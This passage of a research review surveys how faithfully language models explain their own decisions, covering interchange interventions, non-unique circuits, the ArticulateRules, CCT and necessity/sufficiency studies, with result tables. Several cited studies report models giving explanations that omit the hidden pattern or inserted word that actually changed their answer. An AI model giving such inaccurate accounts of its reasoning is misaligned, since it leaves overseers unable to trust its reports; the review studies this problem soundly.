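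They then used some of Si and colleagues' competing features for inference, including domain, word overlap and negation. The source run labelled items by one of these features, while the receiving run had demonstrations labelled only by entailment. The inserted activation produced the predicted answer well above half the time in every setting but one. The receiving run had no information about the other task, so the answer must have come from the activation.

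This experiment used adapted versions of Si and colleagues' instructions, but not their explanations. The instructions came before every example because no prompt without them worked well enough. The experiment also traced the model's answer about a property rather than the property itself. The answer to "Do all the words overlap?" could look the same in the activations whether the model had compared the words or relied on a correlated property such as length.

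### More than one account can pass the test

A successful intervention doesn't prove that an account of how a model works is the only correct one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect score would identify a correct structure but "perhaps not the only correct abstraction". *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested how serious this problem is in networks small enough to check nearly every possibility.

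One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". The researchers tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons with perfect scores on interchange interventions, including at least one for each algorithm.

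They also searched for circuits, which are subsets of neurons and connections that reproduce the network's behaviour by themselves. They found 85 that did so perfectly, with an average of more than 500 valid interpretations each. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network but fell as the network learned more tasks at once, up to four. This offers some hope for language models, which learn a great many tasks.

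Evidence from language models suggests that the problem isn't limited to toy networks. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve chosen neurons on questions that needed two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Inserting activations from a question about the first step made the models favour the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases across three models. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce this effect alone. Similarly, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible analysis choices and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

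Yavuz also found that a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without carrying relevant information. On questions about capital cities, setting twelve neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead over the alternative by 27%, while random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the twelve neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The model depended on a signal from them that was nearly the same for every question, so they probably didn't carry information about any particular city.

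One reply to the identifiability objection is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over methods such as DAS. Critics argued that these methods can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how a model works. Defenders answered that the explanations still let researchers predict and control the model's behaviour.

That defence is reasonable if the aim is to steer a model towards length, but weaker if the aim is to say how the model normally chooses its label. Claiming that the model uses one particular algorithm requires a unique circuit, but the more modest claim that information about length at a certain position affects the digit does not.

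### Applying these methods to templated explanations

Nobody appears to have published a study that applies interchange interventions to templated explanations. Tao and colleagues' experiment is the closest, since it uses several of the same features. A direct test would need a model with public weights that already shows the effect of the templates. It could separate three routes to the digit:

| Intervention on a short review | Result to look for | What it would suggest |
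|---|---|---|
| Just before the model writes "shorter", insert the activation from a long review | The model writes "longer" | The activation carries a judgement that decides the sentence |
| Leave "shorter" in the text, but insert the activations from "longer" | The digit changes | The digit depends on the information at that word |
| Keep the sentence fixed and extend the review past 40 words | The digit changes | The model can judge length without using the sentence |

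The source and base reviews should have the same sentiment, so that a swap doesn't change both features at once. Following Yavuz's control, the researcher should also insert activations from another short review. This insertion should leave the sentence and the digit unchanged.

The first result could still be due to copying, because the inserted activation might carry only the next word, "longer", and no general judgement of length. One way to check, suggested by Tao and colleagues' approach, is to use different words for the same feature in the receiving prompt, such as "brief" and "extended". If an activation from a prompt with "shorter" and "longer" leads the model to write "extended", it must carry more than the word "longer".

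## Testing the features a model says it used

A template about length leads the model to write about length for the test review, even if the review's sentiment then determines the digit. To test reporting, the last of the three questions about the noodle review, researchers need a setting where the model chooses which feature to name and can name the wrong one.

### Following a feature without reporting it

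A model that follows explanations well may still misreport the feature behind a label, because it can explain the label by working out what would usually justify it. Suppose templates about domain have led a model to label film reviews "1". If someone asks why it gave "1" to a favourable film review, it could answer that the review is favourable, since people often sort reviews by sentiment.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) see this as a general weakness of self-explanations. They argue that a model writes its explanations by the same process as its answers, and has no separate access to how it reached a particular answer. This makes accurate reports less likely but still possible, since a model could learn to predict its own behaviour as it learns to predict other things.

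In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), a well-known early example, Turpin and colleagues wrote few-shot prompts with a hidden pattern in the demonstrations, such as the correct option always being (A). The pattern influenced the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention it.

### Rules that models could apply but not state

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) tests whether models can state a rule that they can apply. Its dataset, ArticulateRules, has 29 kinds of rule about five-word strings, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". In one task, the model sees demonstrations and then labels a string "True" or "False". In the other tasks, it sees similar demonstrations and either states the rule in its own words or chooses between two statements of it.

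A model that labels ordinary strings correctly may have learned a slightly different rule, so the researchers also tested altered strings. For example, they replaced "cat" with "gato" or put a space in the middle of a word. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 64 demonstrations, averaged over the three rules that each model applied best:

| Model | Labels ordinary strings | Labels altered strings | Chooses the rule from two | States the rule |
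|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 95.8 | 82.2 | 51.0 | 0.0 |
| babbage | 91.7 | 72.6 | 51.0 | 0.0 |
| curie | 93.8 | 76.1 | 43.8 | 1.0 |
| davinci | 99.0 | 89.8 | 44.8 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 93.1 | 100 | 71.9 |

Davinci, one of the two models in Si and colleagues' experiment, labelled nearly every ordinary string correctly but could rarely state the rule. It did no better than chance at picking the correct statement out of two. GPT-4 did far better, but each average covers that model's own best three rules, so the rules may differ between models.

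Even GPT-4's correct statements may not be reports about itself. It could have worked out the rule from the demonstrations in the prompt, as a person would, without any information about how it labels strings. Sherburn and colleagues therefore treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient for faithful self-explanation.

They then fine-tuned davinci on 300 ordinary examples, which increased the number of rules it applied with more than 90% accuracy from 5 to 20. The researchers kept ten rules that it now applied perfectly to ordinary strings and trained it on 500 altered strings. It then labelled more than 90% of both kinds of string correctly for all ten rules, but it didn't state any rule correctly in 200 attempts.

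Training the model on 500 correct explanations, none of them for the rule being tested, helped only a little. Accuracy rose to 40%, 15% and 5% on three of the rules and stayed at 0% on the other seven. Similar training worked better when the model had to choose between two statements. Its average accuracy over the ten rules then rose from 54% to 79%. Before this training, it had chosen correctly only 8% of the time when the rule was that the string does not start with a certain word. That is far below chance, so the model must have consistently favored the wrong statement.

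Sherburn and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have added something like a simple classifier at the end of the network, which the rest of the model couldn't describe. They didn't test this idea.

### The right words in the wrong rule

Many of davinci's wrong statements contained the right words. When the rule was that the string does not contain "suffix", the model wrote that it contains "suffix" and a word starting with "s". When the rule was that the string starts with "oh", the model wrote that it contains "oh" and "less" in alphabetical order. A test that checks only whether the explanation mentions the important word would accept both statements, even though the first is nearly the opposite of the true rule.

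In principle, the model could have used the rule it stated, even if that rule differed from the intended one. The researchers read hundreds of statements to check this and found none that differed from the intended rule but still described the model's labels.

A more systematic check is to apply the stated rule and compare the labels. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, do this with two models. The first labels texts according to a prompt, and the second sees only the labelled texts and tries to reconstruct the prompt. The score depends on how well the labels from the original and reconstructed prompts agree on new texts. Spangher and colleagues prefer this to comparing the prompts' wording because a reconstructed rule can sound right without giving the right labels.

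### Inserting a word and checking the explanation

In most tasks, researchers don't know which rule a model uses. Atanasova and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by inserting a word into the text. If the model's label changed and its new explanation didn't mention the word, they counted the explanation as unfaithful.

In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) identified two flaws in this test. A model can pass every time by repeating the whole text as its explanation, because the text always contains the inserted word. The result also depends only on the model's top label, so a word that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% can count as important, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% doesn't.

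Their alternative, the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), measures whether explanations are more likely to mention words that matter more. For each insertion, the researchers compare the label probabilities before and after it, P and Q, using the total variation distance:

```
TVD = ½ × Σ |P(label) − Q(label)|
```

This is the amount of probability that moves between labels. If the probability of "1" falls from 80% to 35%, the probability of "0" rises by as much, and the TVD is 0.45. The CCT score is the correlation between the TVD and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word:

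```
CCT = (mean TVD if mentioned − mean TVD if not) / (standard deviation of TVD) × √(q(1 − q))
```

Here q is the share of explanations that mention the inserted word. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means that mentions are unrelated to importance. A model can no longer score well by repeating the whole text, because mentioning every word gives no information about which ones matter.

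In one example, the text describes a carriage pulled by four horses, and Llama 2 70B must judge whether it follows that the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" produced a TVD of 0.7. The model then explained that the horses are not scrawny because they are joyous. Mentioning a word that mattered counts in the explanation's favour, even though joyous horses could well be scrawny.

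Siegel and colleagues gave Llama 2 models 20 demonstrations with human-written explanations. The table gives results for the 70B model when it labelled first and explained afterwards. In ComVE, the model picks which of two sentences defies common sense.

| Dataset | Label-changing words that the explanation left out | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| Inference (e-SNLI) | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Commonsense questions (ECQA) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
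| Common sense (ComVE) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

Explanations on ECQA scored best on the older test and worst on the newer one. They tended to repeat much of the question, so they often mentioned the inserted word whether or not it affected the model's answer. Siegel and colleagues warn that the example explanations in a prompt can affect faithfulness as much as the choice of model. A model that follows the style of those examples may therefore give less informative explanations.

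### Short explanations and large models

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 75 models from 13 families in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* and found that the length of explanations also affects CCT scores. They introduced a simpler version, the phi-CCT, which uses only whether the top label changed. It accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT scores and works for models whose probabilities aren't available.

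Both versions favour short explanations because most inserted words have little effect. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the label that Qwen2.5 72B gave. At that rate, 14 of 1,000 insertions change the label. Suppose a terse model mentions 50% of those 14 words and 5% of the others, while a wordy model mentions 90% and 45%. The gap is 45 percentage points for both models, but the phi-CCT is 0.23 for the terse model and 0.11 for the wordy one. If half of the insertions changed the label, the scores would be almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

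To separate faithfulness from brevity, the researchers asked each instruction-tuned model for explanations of several lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive. They plotted the share of important words that the explanations mentioned against the share of unimportant ones, and measured the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means mentions are unrelated to importance, and 1 is a perfect score. Within each family, larger models scored higher. Models that were more accurate on the tasks also tended to do better on every measure of faithfulness.

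Large models still gave some clearly unfaithful explanations. One text describes a man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the question is whether the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5 72B assigned a 99.8% probability to the answer that the text doesn't settle this. After the researchers inserted "greyish" before "building", it assigned 93.8% to the man being outdoors, but its explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

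The improvement with size may have little to do with self-knowledge. On common-sense tasks, a competent model may use the reasons people find plausible, so a model trained to write plausible explanations could write faithful ones by coincidence. Siegel and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest testing it on tasks with more than one plausible route to the answer.

Inserting single words also misses redundant reasons. If a text already contains one sufficient reason for a label, adding a second may hardly change the probabilities, even if the model would rely equally on both. Checking whether an explanation mentions the inserted word is crude too, because one that calls the word irrelevant still counts.

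### Training models to mention what mattered

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to do better on this kind of test. They inserted either a random word or a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

They first trained the models to say whether an insertion had changed their own decision. On new texts from the same datasets, the correlation between the models' answers and the truth rose from 0.11 or less to between 0.54 and 0.66. But when these models explained their decisions, they still failed to mention insertions that had changed those decisions, and often wrote that the inserted word had no effect.

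Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others, was more successful at this. The model was rewarded for mentioning an insertion that had changed its decision, or for leaving out one that hadn't. The phi-CCT reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen with random words, and 0.66 and 0.61 with hints. The paper reports the same two figures for hints, to three decimal places, in the detection experiment, so one pair may be a copying error.

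The improvement carried over to new datasets but mostly not to the other kind of insertion. The exception was Llama, which scored 0.18 on hints after training only on random words. Training Llama on hints didn't help with random words, and Qwen showed no similar transfer in either direction.

Half of the insertions in the training data changed the model's decision, so a model couldn't do well by always mentioning the insertion or never mentioning it. The explanations became shorter, especially when they left out the insertion, but they didn't copy more of the text.

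A more serious problem is that Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions mattered before training and didn't update those records as the models changed. They acknowledge that part of the gain could come from the models' decisions shifting to match the old records rather than from better explanations. They also didn't measure whether training made the models worse at the tasks.

### Necessary and sufficient features

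A feature is necessary for a decision if changing it would change the decision, and sufficient if keeping it while removing the rest would preserve the decision. In "A gripping film with a superb cast", "gripping" and "superb" might each be sufficient on its own for a favourable label. If so, neither is necessary.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, measured both properties for features that models said they had used. In one task, the model matched a client with one of 13 financial advisors, using 18 client features such as age and financial goals. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5, where each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages from eight categories, such as profanity or attempts to extract data. Each task had 100 synthetic cases. In each case, the model ranked the three features that it said had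 most influenced its decision.

The researchers scored each feature f with these formulas:

```
necessity(f)   = (1 / n) × Σ 1[M(x with f changed) ≠ y]
sufficiency(f) = (1 / n) × Σ 1[M(x with only f kept) = y]
```

Here x is the original input, y is the model's decision on it, and M gives the decision on an edited input. The researchers ran each edited input three times, and n is the number of runs that gave a valid answer. If changing a client's age led to a different advisor in two of three valid runs, the necessity of age would be 0.67.

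To measure necessity, the researchers changed a client feature to the most different valid value, or deleted a risky passage. To measure sufficiency, they replaced the other 17 client features with "[UNKNOWN]", or deleted the other risky passages. They always kept the list of advisors and the ordinary request.

The next table gives the average rank correlation between the order in which a model listed its three features and the features' measured scores. The paper counts eight models, but four are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort.

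| Model | Advisors: necessity | Advisors: sufficiency | Risk: necessity | Risk: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
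| GPT-5.4, high | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

A random order would give an average correlation of 0. With three features and no ties, swapping two adjacent features in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. The models' rankings therefore contained some information, but they were often wrong.

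The models also left out important features. In 57.6% of advisor recommendations, at least one unlisted feature had a higher necessity score than the weakest of the three listed ones, and the figure for sufficiency was 58.1%. The figures for the risk task were 25.8% and 8.9%, but in that task a model that listed three of the passages in a prompt could leave out at most one.

Some of these omissions probably reflect noise. The comparison is between the highest of fifteen scores and the lowest of three, and each score comes from only three runs. Pawar and colleagues don't report how often such omissions would occur if a model listed features at random. Their other results are more favorable to the models. In the advisor task, the three listed features had an average necessity of 0.584, compared with 0.561 for the three highest-scoring features among the other fifteen. A random list would probably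 have scored much lower.

Across all the advisor cases, the features that models listed most often tended to have the highest necessity, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.69 in the risk task. There, the models listed jailbreak attempts (attempts to get around a model's safety rules) most often, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more influence on the ratings.

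### Reasoning effort and fixed feature names

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which features to list. In the advisor task, the share of responses that left out a feature with higher sufficiency fell from 76% without reasoning to 60%, 48% and 40% at low, medium and high effort. In the risk task, it fell from 25% to 12%, 9% and 3%. The order of the listed features didn't improve as steadily, and its correlation with necessity was lower at high effort than at medium effort in both tasks.

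The models had to choose feature names from a fixed list. When the researchers repeated the question, 24% of the entries in the models' advisor explanations changed, compared with 93% when the models used their own words. Part of the difference comes from paraphrases, which count as changes when a model uses its own words. Pawar and colleagues point out that a stable explanation can still be wrong. Fixed names do, however, make it clear which feature to edit.

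A fixed list also prevents a model from naming anything that isn't on it, such as an advisor's position in the list of candidates. The prompt also revealed roughly what the researchers would measure, because it instructed the models to consider whether changing each feature would change the outcome and whether that feature alone would determine it. The scores might be lower without this guidance.

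### Asking a model to reverse its own label

A model can explain its label for a text by editing the text instead of listing features. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), each model labelled a text, tried to reverse that label with the smallest possible edit, and then labelled the edited version. The edit counted as faithful if the label changed.

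Researchers tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on film reviews and inference. Larger models did much better. On reviews, the average success rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and on inference it rose from 20% to 89%. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

This test measures a model's knowledge of the task as well as its knowledge of itself. In the paper's example, the model changes a review that calls a film dull and predictable into one that calls it engaging and enjoyable. Nearly any competent classifier would reverse its label after that edit, so we learn little about this particular model from its success. A stricter test would check whether a model's edits reverse its own labels more reliably than they reverse other models' labels.

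Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking the model to list the words that had caused its label and then change only those. This usually produced smaller edits that overlapped more with the evidence people had marked as important. They say that it also lowered faithfulness, but their detailed results are more mixed. This prompt had a higher success rate than the plain one in 11 of 20 comparisons, but a lower rate with the three largest Qwen models on both tasks. Explanations can still look more human without becoming more faithful.

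### Edits that are unnatural or change several features

Most of these tests rely on edited texts, which Herrewijnen and colleagues argue makes them unsuitable for evaluating self-explanations. Removing a comma can change a model's answer, and even the same input can produce different answers on different runs. Removing one part of a text can also change the effect of the others. Models sometimes still predict a sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses one, and an unnatural text can make a model refuse to answer.

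Researchers have several ways to limit these problems. Siegel and colleagues had a language model judge which insertions sounded natural. In 2024 they kept the top 20%, but later found that many of these were still very unnatural and kept only the top 5%. Cheah and colleagues also ranked insertions by naturalness, but acknowledged that some could still change a sentence's meaning.

Pawar and colleagues changed client features to other valid values instead of "[UNKNOWN]" because that word might itself affect a recommendation. However, their sufficiency test used "[UNKNOWN]" for 17 features at once. Valid values can also contradict each other. If the researchers change a retired person's age to the youngest bracket, the model may react to the contradiction instead of the age.

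Edits that should leave a feature unchanged give a useful baseline, as Yang and colleagues found with reworded medical questions. Pawar and colleagues made such edits by replacing risky passages with others from the same category. In tests with two Claude models, the rating still changed about 31% of the time. Replacing the passage for the first-listed feature with one from a different category changed the rating 71% of the time. The category mattered, but a substantial part of a necessity score can come from the exact wording.

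An odd text matters less if the aim is only to explain the model's decision on that text. If "greyish" changes a model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it, even if the word sounds strange there. Siegel and colleagues similarly argue that it is still important to know why a model decides as it does on confusing inputs, such as ComVE items where an insertion leaves both sentences sensible or both absurd. But a model that does badly on tests with strange sentences might still explain its decisions on ordinary sentences well.

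### Self-reports without edited texts

Disambiguating items can be ordinary texts, so they avoid the editing problem. Underspecified demonstrations have the further advantage that studying them can't show whether the model uses entailment or domain, because they fit both. In Sherburn and colleagues' test, GPT-4 could have found the correct rule by studying the demonstrations.

In Si and colleagues' baseline, davinci's labels in the inference task mostly matched the domain of the texts. If someone had asked davinci which feature it was using, "entailment" would have sounded plausible, but the accurate answer would have been domain or something correlated with it.

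A researcher could ask a current model this question for many pairs of features, giving both names in random order. The most informative pairs would be those where the model's labels follow the less obvious feature, because on the others it could be right just by naming the task people would expect.
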